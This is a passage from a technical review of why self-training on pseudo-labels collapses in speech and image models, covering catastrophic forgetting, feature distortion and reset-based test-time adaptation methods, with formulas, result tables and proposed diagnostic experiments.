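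A good start doesn't guarantee stability either, as the collapse of the pre-trained ViT-Base shows.

### Why true labels still matter after the start

Bae, Aldeneh and colleagues (2026) found in *A Practical Recipe for Semi-Supervised Federated ASR* that even a fully trained speech network could collapse if it stopped training on true transcripts. They simulated federated learning, in which recordings stay on people's devices. A server sends out the network, each device trains its copy on pseudo-labels for its own recordings, and the server averages the changes. The server can also train the network between rounds on some transcribed speech of its own.

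In the least stable version, each device's current network produced its own labels. Bae and colleagues first trained the network to convergence on 100 hours of transcribed audiobooks, then varied how often the server updated it using that same data. Without these updates, training diverged. The word error rate was 12.8% when updates followed 10% of rounds, and it settled between 10% and 11% when they followed 20% or more.

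Bae and colleagues provide strong evidence that the choice of transcribed data can decide whether self-training collapses, even with identical starting weights. They adapted one network trained on audiobooks to short recordings from volunteers. Training converged when the server kept using audiobook transcripts and diverged when it used transcripts of TED talks.

In another experiment, Bae and colleagues trained the initial network on TED talks and then adapted it to audiobooks. Stopping the initial training at 400,000 steps instead of 800,000 delayed the divergence but didn't prevent it, so overfitting seems to be only part of the explanation.

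The problem was traced to noisy updates on the server. In the TED-to-audiobook experiment, heavily masking parts of the transcribed recordings made training collapse after about 3,800 rounds. The model's transcripts were nearly empty, with many deleted words and almost no inserted ones. Milder masking prevented the collapse. Across 11 pairs of datasets, five runs diverged when each device labelled its own recordings, and all five converged with milder masking and server batches ten times larger. With a slower EMA teacher whose labels stayed fixed within each round, none of the 11 diverged, even without these changes.

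Fixed labels can still reduce accuracy if the student trains on them for too long. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a network that learned to label emotion and emphasis in speech from a small labelled set. With 50 epochs between labelling rounds and 1% of the emphasis labels, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten epochs per round gave the most consistent results. The longer rounds probably let the network fit the wrong labels more closely before the next round could correct them.

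Self-training can also damage a speech network in ways that an ordinary test barely shows. *Pay Attention to CTC* (Haliassos, Mira and Petridis, 2026) studied a network that writes a transcript one piece at a time, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. It compared two ways for an EMA teacher to produce the pseudo-labels. The teacher continued either from its own previous output or from a CTC transcript, which is less prone to such chains of errors. On videos like the labelled ones, the WER was 3.0% with the first method and 3.3% with the second. On unfamiliar videos, it was 45.1% with the first and 35.1% with the second.

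## Does catastrophic forgetting make the collapse permanent?

A lasting collapse doesn't require pre-training, since Cai and colleagues' vision transformers were not pre-trained and lost nearly all their accuracy. Chen and colleagues nevertheless blame catastrophic forgetting for the failure of their pre-trained networks to recover. They state this without qualification in their introduction, but write "partly due" in their results section. The paper they cite is about networks that learn several tasks in turn from true labels rather than pseudo-labels. Their explanation is plausible, but neither that paper nor their own accuracy curves test it.

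### What catastrophic forgetting is

McCloskey and Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989 with an experiment described in French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a network on 17 sums that add one to a number until it got all of them right, then on 17 sums that add two. Its accuracy on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of practice on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. The network stored both sets of sums in the same weights, so learning the second set overwrote the first. Shared weights also allow a network to generalise, so it is hard to design one that avoids the problem.

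*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), which Chen and colleagues cite, defines catastrophic forgetting as the abrupt loss of knowledge about an earlier task when a network trains on a later one. It happens because the later training changes weights that mattered for the earlier task. If training mixes examples from both tasks, the network doesn't forget, because the training loss then covers both.

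Chen and colleagues' networks were pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on a new task, such as telling aircraft apart. Forgetting here means losing ability on ImageNet, but their curves show accuracy on aircraft, and a network could forget most of ImageNet and still classify aircraft very accurately. Forgetting can explain the collapse only if the network lost features that the new task also needs and the new task has too few labels to rebuild them.

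### How wrong labels could overwrite good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse a linear model that is simple enough to show the mechanism. A matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into features $Bx$, and a head $v$ turns those features into a prediction $v^\top Bx$. Suppose the model trains on $x$ with the label $\hat{y}$, a squared-error loss and a learning rate $\eta$. From their gradient formula, one update changes the features of another input $x'$ by

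$$\Delta B\,x' = 2\eta\,\big(\hat{y} - v^\top Bx\big)\,\big(x^\top x'\big)\,v$$

The first bracket is the gap between the label and the prediction, and the second measures how much the two inputs overlap. A wrong label for $x$ therefore changes the features of $x'$ unless the inputs have nothing in common. For example, if the true label is +1 but the model predicts −0.2, the pseudo-label is −1 and the gap is −0.8, whereas the true label would have given +1.2. Because the gap has the wrong sign, the update moves the features of every similar input in the wrong direction.

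FixMatch's loss doesn't counteract this, because it includes only images from the new task. Weight decay doesn't help either, since it pulls the weights towards zero and not towards their pre-trained values. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds the missing term:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\big)^2$$

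Here $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_i$ is one weight and $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is its value after the old task. $F_i$ estimates how much that weight matters for the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight preserved much of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned new tasks and remembered the earlier ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the method in a paper with the same title and also found much less forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

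A network trained from scratch has no features from an earlier task to lose. It can lose features it learned during the run, but the images and labels it learned them from are still in the training set, so further training can rebuild them. A network pre-trained on ImageNet learned its features from more than a million photographs that are not in the fine-tuning set. If it loses those features, four labelled images per class can't replace them.

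Even complete forgetting wouldn't necessarily make a collapse permanent. A network with no useful features left would be roughly where training from scratch begins, and FixMatch reached 50.6% on CIFAR-100 from that starting point. But FixMatch trained for a million steps, while Chen and colleagues' pre-trained runs had 40,000, so forgetting could make recovery too slow to see in a short run. It would prevent recovery permanently only if the collapsed weights were harder to train than random ones. That is possible, but it would need separate evidence.

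### Low accuracy doesn't mean the features are gone

Early researchers found that a network can fail a test completely and still retain much of what it learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, measured forgetting by how long a network took to relearn the old material. According to French's review, networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. Later researchers found that some forgetting is deeper and that relearning isn't always quick.

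Chen and colleagues' accuracy curves, like the original test, measure only whether answers are right or wrong, so they don't show how quickly a collapsed network would recover with better labels.

Early evidence also suggests that relevant pre-training protects against forgetting. French's workshop report, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, summarises experiments in which Hetherington first trained networks on a large set of items similar to those they would learn later. This virtually eliminated forgetting, because the networks represented the new items with less overlap. However, the new items had correct labels and closely matched the earlier ones. Neither was true of Chen and colleagues' pre-trained runs, so forgetting could still have occurred there. Even so, Hetherington's result makes it unsafe to assume that pre-trained networks are especially prone to forgetting.

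### Other reasons why accuracy might not return

A damaged head could cause the entire drop while the backbone still produces good features. In FixMatch, the head that learns from the pseudo-labels also produces the next ones, so its mistakes persist even if the features would support correct answers. On CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues trained the head that produces pseudo-labels on true labels only and added a second head to learn from the pseudo-labels. For a model with supervised pre-training, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 58.2% when the second head was linear and to 60.6% when it was nonlinear.

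Chen and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear head helped by protecting the features from biased pseudo-labels. The first gain suggests that damage to the head matters, and the second suggests that damage to the features may matter too. The experiment can't cleanly separate the two effects, because a better head produces better pseudo-labels, which improve the features. The original FixMatch run hadn't collapsed, so it provides little evidence about why a collapsed network fails to recover.

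A second possibility is that some classes stop receiving pseudo-labels. Let $z_k$ be the network's score for class $k$ before it converts the scores into probabilities. For an image with pseudo-label $\hat{q}$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}(\hat{q} = k)$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. Training moves the score in the opposite direction to the gradient. If no unlabelled image receives the label $k$, every accepted pseudo-label lowers the score for $k$, and only the four labelled images of that class raise it. In Chen and colleagues' pre-trained CIFAR-100 run, at least one class had no predictions after about 5,000 steps. This could keep accuracy low indefinitely without any loss of features. However, it could happen from scratch too, so it doesn't explain why only one starting point would recover.

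Once the network has memorised the labelled images, their gradients may also be too small to correct it. If the network gives a labelled image's true class a probability of 0.999, the gradient on that class's score is only 0.001 in size. If it gives an unlabelled image's wrong pseudo-label a probability of 0.70, the corresponding gradient is 0.30, which is 300 times as large. The network could therefore classify all 400 labelled CIFAR-100 images correctly while its accuracy on other images collapses. A pre-trained network may reach this state sooner, because good features make a small labelled set easy to fit. The loss on labelled images during the failures would show whether this happened, but Chen and colleagues don't report it.

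The last possibility is that training ended too soon. Chen and colleagues used a cosine schedule for the pre-trained runs, which lowers the learning rate slowly at first and then faster. If it fell to zero by the end, as cosine schedules often do, the share of the total learning rate still to come after a fraction $s$ of the run is

$$1 - s - \frac{\sin(\pi s)}{\pi}$$

This is 52% after 10,000 of the 40,000 steps, 18% after 20,000 and 2.5% after 30,000, so the network could barely change its weights after a late drop.

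The published Aircraft curve ends at step 15,000, when the learning rate would still have been about 69% of its initial value. A falling learning rate therefore can't explain why accuracy hadn't recovered by then, unless Chen and colleagues shortened the learning-rate schedule for that run. The CUB curve covers all 40,000 steps, so a low learning rate is a more plausible obstacle to recovery there, depending on when accuracy dropped.

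### Fine-tuning changes features even with true labels

Kumar and colleagues measured what fine-tuning does to pre-trained features when every label is correct. They compared it with linear probing, which freezes the backbone and trains only the head. On new images similar to the training images, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing 82.9%. On images of a different kind, such as photographs when the training images were sketches, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing 66.2%.

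Kumar and colleagues explain the difference with the linear model. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that overlap with the training data and leaves the others as they were. The head then adapts to the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones. They call this feature distortion, and checked it on Living-17, a set of animal photographs, by measuring how far a ResNet-50's features moved.

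| Training method | Average movement, familiar kinds of image | Average movement, unfamiliar kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from a random head | 0.0188 | 0.0167 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |

Most of the movement came from starting with a random head, which makes large errors at first. The backbone changes to compensate before the head is useful. Fitting the head first made the movement nearly 20 times smaller, and average accuracy on the unfamiliar images rose to 68.9%.

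Chen and colleagues' networks also started with new heads, and their early labels were less reliable, so their features probably changed too. Kumar and colleagues add that when the training set is very small, the features can fail even on new images of the same kind. They cite earlier work in which linear probing could beat fine-tuning when labels were very scarce, although fine-tuning won on all 11 datasets with more than 30 examples per class. Chen and colleagues had four labelled examples per class. Pseudo-labelled images cover more of the new task than those few examples do, but their labels may be wrong.

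This is good evidence that pre-trained features can change in harmful ways, but not that the change causes a collapse. Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuned networks improved on the task they were trained for, even though their features had changed. The researchers also stopped training early, at the point of best accuracy, and used at least 20,000 labelled images per dataset.

### When a failed run causes the forgetting

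*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) shows that forgetting can accompany a failure without causing it. The paper investigates why fine-tuning BERT, a language model pre-trained to fill in missing words, sometimes fails completely with true labels. Researchers had often fine-tuned BERT with several random seeds and found that some runs did no better than always choosing the most common class. Many blamed catastrophic forgetting or small datasets.

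Mosbach and colleagues took three failed and three successful runs on a two-class task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They measured how well each fine-tuned model could still fill in missing words, then restored the pre-trained weights one layer at a time, starting from the top. The failed models had forgotten a good deal, but restoring about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the original ability, so the lower layers still worked. The successful models had also forgotten something in their top layers, though much less.

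The failed models had not learned the new task. Their training loss stayed near $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which is what a model gets by giving both classes a probability of 0.5, so new knowledge couldn't have displaced the old. The gradients in the lower layers had almost vanished, while those in the top layers remained large enough to change the weights there. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the failure to train caused the forgetting.

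Training length mattered more than the amount of data. With only 1,000 examples and the usual three epochs, many more runs failed. When Mosbach and colleagues trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full dataset, only one run failed across three tasks with 25 seeds each. On the sentence task, training for 20 epochs and correcting the optimiser's early step sizes raised mean accuracy from 50.9% to 67.3%.

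They also plotted the loss on a plane through the pre-trained, failed and successful weights. The failed model had settled in a valley of high loss, with a barrier between it and the successful one. A network could therefore remain stuck even if its lower layers still held everything it needed. (A path around the barrier might exist outside that plane.)

The BERT models failed to learn from the beginning, whereas a self-trained image classifier like Chen and colleagues' can reach a good accuracy and then lose it. The BERT models were also trained on correct labels. Even so, the BERT experiment shows that finding forgetting in a collapsed network wouldn't be enough to establish that forgetting caused the collapse. Researchers would also have to check whether successful runs forget too, and whether the forgetting came before the collapse.

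### How far the model has moved from its starting point

For language models, a change in the predictions on the new task can indicate how much a model has forgotten. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured this change with the KL divergence, averaged over inputs $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

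Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the fine-tuned one. If the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the KL divergence is about 0.03 when fine-tuning changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, and about 0.78 when it changes them to 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence grows especially fast when fine-tuning pushes the probability of a previously fairly likely answer close to zero.

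Shenfeld and colleagues first tested how well KL divergence predicts forgetting in a small network trained to classify digits as odd or even and to recognise clothing. They continued training on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy on clothing fell. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the network's internal activations explained 52% to 55%, and changes in its weights explained 34% to 58%. For larger language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

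*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. A straight-line fit would therefore explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The two results suggest that KL divergence is a useful warning sign but an unreliable measure of how much a particular model has forgotten.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that a model forgot less when it trained on its own answers, with a reward for correct ones, than when it trained on answers from elsewhere. The model's own answers were already fairly likely, so learning from them required a smaller change. Pseudo-labels also come from the model's own predictions, so by the same reasoning a single update should cause little forgetting. But Shenfeld and colleagues used true answers to decide what to reward. Without that check, many small updates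 can add up to a large change in the wrong direction.

KL divergence can't show what happened in Chen and colleagues' runs. Their pre-trained networks had no predictions for the new classes until they received new heads, so researchers would have to measure the divergence from a later starting point, such as the network after training on the labelled images alone. The collapse would also raise the divergence whatever its cause, because a network that stops predicting some classes has changed its predictions a lot. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on the new task is associated with forgetting old ones.

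A model can also lose correct answers permanently without losing any features. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that when a language model is trained with a majority-vote reward, the probability of the most common answer to a problem approaches 1, provided that answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely. If that answer is wrong, the correct one eventually disappears from the model's samples and can't win a later vote. This is closer to a class that no longer receives pseudo-labels than to catastrophic forgetting.

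### Experiments that could decide it

The most direct test is to freeze the backbone of a collapsed network and train a new head on it with thousands of true labels. For comparison, researchers would do the same with the original pre-trained backbone, the backbone from just before the drop and a random one. If the collapsed features gave nearly the same accuracy as those from before the drop, forgetting couldn't explain the collapse. If they were little better than random features, the damage to the backbone would be severe.

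The test is worth repeating with only the four labelled images per class that the original run had, because a new head might do well with thousands of labels and badly with four. In that case the backbone would still contain the information, but the run would have had too few labels to use it. Measuring how far the features moved wouldn't be enough, since activation changes explained only about half of the forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' small network.

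To measure catastrophic forgetting as defined, researchers would also need to take the backbones from both collapsed and successful runs, fit a new ImageNet head on each, and test them on ImageNet photographs. If both had lost similar amounts of accuracy, forgetting would be a normal effect of fine-tuning and a poor explanation of the collapse.

A second group of tests would restore one part of the network at a time. Researchers would save a copy of the network before the drop, combine its backbone with the collapsed head or its head with the collapsed backbone, and then continue normal training. The expected result depends on the cause.

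| Main cause of the lasting drop | New head fitted on collapsed features | Earlier head on collapsed backbone, training continues | Earlier backbone with collapsed head, training continues | Longer training at a higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost features | Low accuracy | Little or slow recovery | Recovery | Slow recovery at best |
| Damaged head or missing classes | High accuracy | Recovery | Little recovery | Little recovery |
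| Schedule too short | Could be either | Depends on the steps left | Depends on the steps left | Recovery |

The predictions are approximate because a head and a backbone adapt to each other during training, so accuracy immediately after a swap could be low even if both parts were sound. A fairer test would fit the head briefly on true labels before pseudo-labelling resumes, and would include a control run with the same extra fitting but no swap. Each restored layer of a ResNet-50 would also need its own batch-normalisation statistics. Restoring layers one at a time, as Mosbach and colleagues did, would show how deep the damage goes.

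Researchers could test whether the schedule was too short by continuing the collapsed run for several hundred thousand steps, once at the final learning rate and once after raising it again. They could also replace the pseudo-labels with true labels for a few thousand steps. If the network then recovered quickly, that would mean it could still learn and that its own labels had prevented it from recovering. As in Hetherington and Seidenberg's test, researchers could measure how much the network had retained by comparing its recovery time with the time taken by the original fine-tuning run and by a network trained from random weights.

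Finally, researchers could mix ImageNet photographs and their labels into training from the start, since a network shouldn't forget a task it keeps training on. If accuracy still dropped but now recovered, that would support Chen and colleagues' explanation. However, any extra true labels might steady training, so a comparison run would need the same number of labelled images from an unrelated task. If those helped just as much, the benefit probably wouldn't come from preserving the ImageNet features.

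## What happens when a deployed model keeps training on its own predictions?

Most of the experiments so far kept some true labels in the training data, but test-time adaptation uses none. A deployed pre-trained classifier keeps updating its weights on the unlabelled images it has to classify, usually because they differ from its training images, for example through fog, darkness or blur. The classifier uses each batch once, for a prediction and an update, and the stream of images may never end. These long streams give a pre-trained network far more time to recover from a drop than Chen and colleagues' runs did.

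### Tent and its trivial solution

Many of these methods build on Tent. As Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) explain in *RDumb*, Tent makes a classifier more confident by minimising the entropy of its predictions:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 when both have a probability of 0.5, 0.33 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and zero when one class has a probability of 1. Entropy is the cross-entropy of a prediction with itself, so Tent is self-training with the predicted probabilities as labels and no confidence threshold.

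If $z_k$ is the network's score for class $k$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\ln p_k + H)$$

The bracketed term is positive for the most likely class unless all classes are equally likely, so each update raises that class's score, whether or not the class is correct.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 cat images and 100 dog images correctly, giving the right class a probability of 0.9 each time. Its average entropy, which Tent uses as its loss, is 0.33. A second classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for every image is right only half the time, but its loss is lower, at 0.06. If that probability rises to 1, the loss reaches zero, its lowest possible value.

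Semi-supervised learning keeps a loss on true labels, which penalises predicting the same class for every image. With ten equally common classes, a network that always gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest equally among the other classes has a loss of about 6.1 on the labelled images. Tent has no loss on true labels, so it relies on starting from a good classifier and training only a small part of it, the scale and shift that follow each batch normalisation. It also computes the normalisation statistics from the incoming images.

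### Which methods survived 7.5 million images

Press and colleagues built a long test called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). It distorts ImageNet photographs with two effects at a time, such as blur and snow, and gradually strengthens one while weakening the other. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test. With 64 images per batch, that is about 117,000 updates, nearly three times as many as in Chen and colleagues' pre-trained runs. The test keeps the difficulty roughly constant within a run, so a fall in accuracy reflects changes in the network rather than harder images.

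The table gives average accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-50, over nine runs at each level of difficulty. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New batch statistics, no weight updates | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| RPL (pseudo-labels from a teacher, with a loss that tolerates wrong labels) | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
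| SLR (similar to entropy, with a penalty for uneven class predictions) | 22.2 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| CPL (a loss found by meta-learning) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| CoTTA (a slow teacher, with 0.1% of weights restored at each step) | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA (entropy on confident and varied predictions only) | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for leaving the starting weights) | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
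| RDumb (ETA with a full reset every 1,000 updates) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Press and colleagues count a model as collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same network without adaptation. By that measure, five methods collapsed at all three levels and ETA collapsed at two. Recomputing the batch statistics raised accuracy considerably, but in most cases the weight updates then lowered it by far more.

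Of the earlier methods that update weights, only EATA stayed above the unadapted ResNet-50 throughout. It failed with a vision transformer, however, scoring 38.5% on the medium streams, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb. Doubling the strength of its penalty lowered accuracy further, to 16.5%.

RDumb works because ETA adapts quickly. On a new kind of distortion, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 updates and then declined more slowly than it had improved, so a network reset every 1,000 updates stays near its best accuracy most of the time. The exact interval mattered little, as resetting every 500 to 2,000 updates gave accuracies between 46.0% and 46.7% on a separate test. But resets don't always help. With a Swin transformer on the hard streams, RDumb scored 8.0%, below the unadapted network's 9.3%.

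A short test can miss all this. On the older stream, a tenth as long, ETA averaged 43.8% and gave no sign of collapse.

### Large weights come after the collapse

Press and colleagues tracked the model's weights while ETA ran without resets on a medium stream. The weights grew in every layer, but the growth became visible only well after accuracy had collapsed. Although larger weights make predictions more confident and so lower the entropy, their growth is therefore more likely a consequence of collapse than a trigger, and an alarm based on weight size would come too late.

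Press and colleagues conclude that restraining the weights isn't enough to avoid collapse. EATA's results with the ResNet-50 suggest that restraining them can still help, perhaps because EATA's penalty limits where the weights move as well as how large they become.

They also reproduced the collapse with two clouds of points and a linear classifier behind a batch-normalisation layer. After training on clean data, they rotated the clouds slightly and added noise, mostly at right angles to the line between the class centres. With a noise variance of 4, Tent found an accurate classifier and kept it. With a variance of 25, it first found an accurate classifier, then moved on to a confident but mostly useless one that split the points along the direction of the noise. So even a linear model can improve at first and then collapse under the same loss.

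### A collapse model with two bell curves

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) study an even simpler case in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, with a single number as the input. The classifier describes each class $y$ by a bell curve with an estimated mean $\hat{\mu}_y$ and variance. It repeats two steps:

1. Give each new point the label of the class whose curve is higher at that point.
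2. Move the mean of each class a little towards the average of the points that received its label, $\hat{\mu}_y \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\hat{\mu}_y + \alpha\,\bar{x}_y$, and update the variance in the same way.

The classifier starts with the correct curves. To imitate difficult images, Hoang and colleagues then flip some correct class-1 labels to class 0. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the share of points labelled 0 at step $t$ that really belong to class 1. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the true shares of the classes, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ their true means, and every label of 1 is correct, then a share $p_0/(1-\epsilon_t)$ of all points receives the label 0. The expected estimate of the class-0 mean, $u_t$, follows

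$$u_t = u_{t-1} + \frac{\alpha p_0}{1-\epsilon_t}\Big[(1-\epsilon_t)\mu_0 + \epsilon_t\mu_1 - u_{t-1}\Big]$$

The estimate moves towards a blend of the two true means. It keeps approaching $\mu_1$ as long as

$$\epsilon_t > 1 - \frac{|u_{t-1} - \mu_1|}{|\mu_0 - \mu_1|}$$

This limit rises as the estimate moves, so the estimate settles if the error rate is constant. A full collapse happens only if the error rate $\epsilon_t$ keeps rising until it reaches $p_1$, when the model labels every point 0.

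With Hoang and colleagues' values of $\mu_0 = 0$, $\mu_1 = 2$, $p_0 = p_1 = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the condition becomes $\epsilon_t > u_{t-1}/2$. The table applies the formula with an invented error rate that rises every 100 steps.

| Steps | Wrong share of class-0 labels | Points labelled 0 | Class-0 mean at the end | Error rate needed to move further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 10% | 56% | 0.19 | 9.4% |
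| 101–200 | 20% | 63% | 0.39 | 19.6% |
| 201–300 | 30% | 71% | 0.59 | 29.7% |
| 301–400 | 40% | 83% | 0.80 | 39.9% |
| 401–500 | 50% | 100% | 1.00 | 49.9% |

In each row, the mean almost stops moving before the next increase. The classifier can cause such increases itself. If the two curves have equal variance, the class boundary lies halfway between their means. When the class-0 mean moves from 0 to 0.2, the boundary moves from 1.0 to 1.1, and the share of class-1 points on the wrong side rises from 15.9% to 18.4%. The formula probably overstates the effect of these errors, because points near the boundary shift the mean less than randomly flipped points do.

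In Hoang and colleagues' simulation, flipping 10% of the correct class-1 labels at each step made the error rate climb and the two curves merge. Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate even though it still trained on its own labels, so self-training in this model collapses only when errors are added from outside.

Hoang and colleagues describe collapse as irrecoverable without a reset, but their equations don't establish that. In the derivation, the class-1 curve stays unchanged and the collapsed class-0 curve has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. If the forced errors stopped at that point, choosing the class with the higher curve would label about 84% of points correctly, almost exactly as many as at the start. The derived classifier therefore stays collapsed only because the errors continue. In the simulation, the class-1 curve changes too, so recovery could be harder there.

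The tests on images are better evidence of a lasting collapse. RoTTA, a method with an EMA teacher and a class-balanced memory of recent images, adapted a pre-trained network on CCC. By step 40,200 the network's error had reached 100%, rounded to the nearest point, compared with about 83% without adaptation. It hadn't recovered when the test ended at step 80,000, though it had no true labels to help it. No network in these tests started from random weights, so the tests can't show whether one would have recovered.

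On CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of distortion, repeated 20 times, RoTTA's error rose from 24.6% on the first pass to 70.3% on the last. The collapsed network labelled almost every animal as a deer and vehicles as aeroplanes. Classes with similar features in the original network tended to merge. This fits the model, in which the distance between two means also matters.

### Resetting when something goes wrong

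RDumb resets the network on a schedule, whether or not it needs resetting. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compares accuracy over the ten batches before and after each reset. About 60% of RDumb's resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average. The other 40% lowered it by 11.6 points on average, and the network then took about 214 batches to regain its earlier level. The average reset therefore lowers accuracy by about two points at first. Resetting still helps overall on the hard CCC streams, where the paper's ETA runs scored 0.3% without resets and 9.8% with them.

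Their alternative watches how strongly predictions concentrate on a few classes. It averages the network's scores over a batch, converts them into probabilities $\hat{p}_c$, and computes $\mathcal{C}_t = \sum_c \hat{p}_c \ln \hat{p}_c$, which rises towards zero as one class takes over. A reset happens when $\mathcal{C}_t$ exceeds its own running average $\bar{\mathcal{C}}_{t-1}$. Only a share of the layers returns to the original weights, starting from the output:

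$$r_t = r_0 + \lambda_r\,(\mathcal{C}_t - \bar{\mathcal{C}}_{t-1})$$

where $r_0$ is the minimum share and $\lambda_r$ sets how fast it grows. The method also pulls important weights towards their averages from earlier in the stream, so that a reset doesn't discard everything the network has learned.

Lim and colleagues added this method to ROID, which blends some of the original weights back in during adaptation. On the hard streams, accuracy was 12.5% for ROID alone, 15.4% with RDumb's resets and 22.2% with the adaptive, partial resets. On the easy streams, the three scores were within two points of each other. In a smaller test on a hard stream, the complete method scored 21.4%, compared with 16.0% when every reset covered all the layers and 17.2% when resets came every 20,000 steps. Both the timing and the extent of a reset seem to matter. False alarms did little harm, and accuracy improved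 when Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold so that a correctly adapting network reset more often.

*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) also uses the network's predictions to time resets. One version tracks their entropy, and another tracks their KL divergence from a reference distribution. Each triggers a reset when its value is more than about 2.5 standard deviations from its recent average. On medium CCC streams of a million images, RDumb averaged 41.6% accuracy, while full resets reached 44.2% when triggered by entropy and 43.8% when triggered by KL divergence. The entropy trigger's advantage over RDumb was 5.7 points when the distortions changed fastest and only 0.5 when they changed slowest, as one would expect if the timing of resets explained the gain.

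Mishra's partial resets were no better than RDumb, at about 41.7% with either trigger. They move every weight part of the way back to its original value, $\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta_0 + (1-\lambda)\theta$, where $\theta_0$ are the original weights, whereas Lim and colleagues restore some layers completely and leave the rest unchanged. This difference may explain why partial resets helped in Lim's study but not in Mishra's. Mishra tested only three random orders per speed, so gaps of a point or two between variants mean little.

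### Keeping the teacher at its original weights

A method can also use the original network as a permanent teacher. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* by freezing the teachers in four methods that use EMA teachers, including CoTTA and RoTTA. They ran both versions of each method on five long streams at two batch sizes, which gave 40 comparisons. The EMA versions were at least one point less accurate than the unadapted network in 21 of the 40, and the frozen versions in three.

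The failures took time to appear. With a simple consistency loss on ImageNet distortions repeated 20 times, an EMA teacher seemed to work for the first two or three passes, but accuracy over the whole stream averaged 7.9%, compared with 31.3% for a frozen teacher and 18.0% for the unadapted network. In CoTTA, a slower EMA teacher with a momentum of 0.9999 beat the frozen one over 20 repetitions but fell well below it over 100. This fits the earlier calculation, in which delay slows a growing error without stopping it.

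Freezing the teacher lowers accuracy when an EMA teacher would have worked. On the repeated ImageNet stream, CoTTA averaged 52.8% accuracy with its EMA teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one. Updating the teacher during the first pass and then freezing it gave 45.0%, but doing the same on another dataset lowered accuracy by 6.9 points.

Simple resets worked well in these tests. With 64 images per batch, RDumb averaged 53.3% accuracy over the five streams, compared with 50.4% for the best frozen-teacher method and 17.4% for Tent. With ten images per batch, the frozen-teacher method did better than RDumb, averaging 48.8% to RDumb's 46.2%. Sójka and colleagues object that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each reset, which could matter more to a user than the average.

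Two studies got different results with Tent on CIFAR-10. Press and colleagues ran it on 100 million distorted images without a collapse, whereas Sójka and colleagues measured 20.1% accuracy over a much shorter stream, compared with 56.5% without adaptation. Differences in learning rate or network could explain this, since Sójka and colleagues found that several related methods failed when they raised the learning rate.

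### What recovery after a reset reveals about the cause

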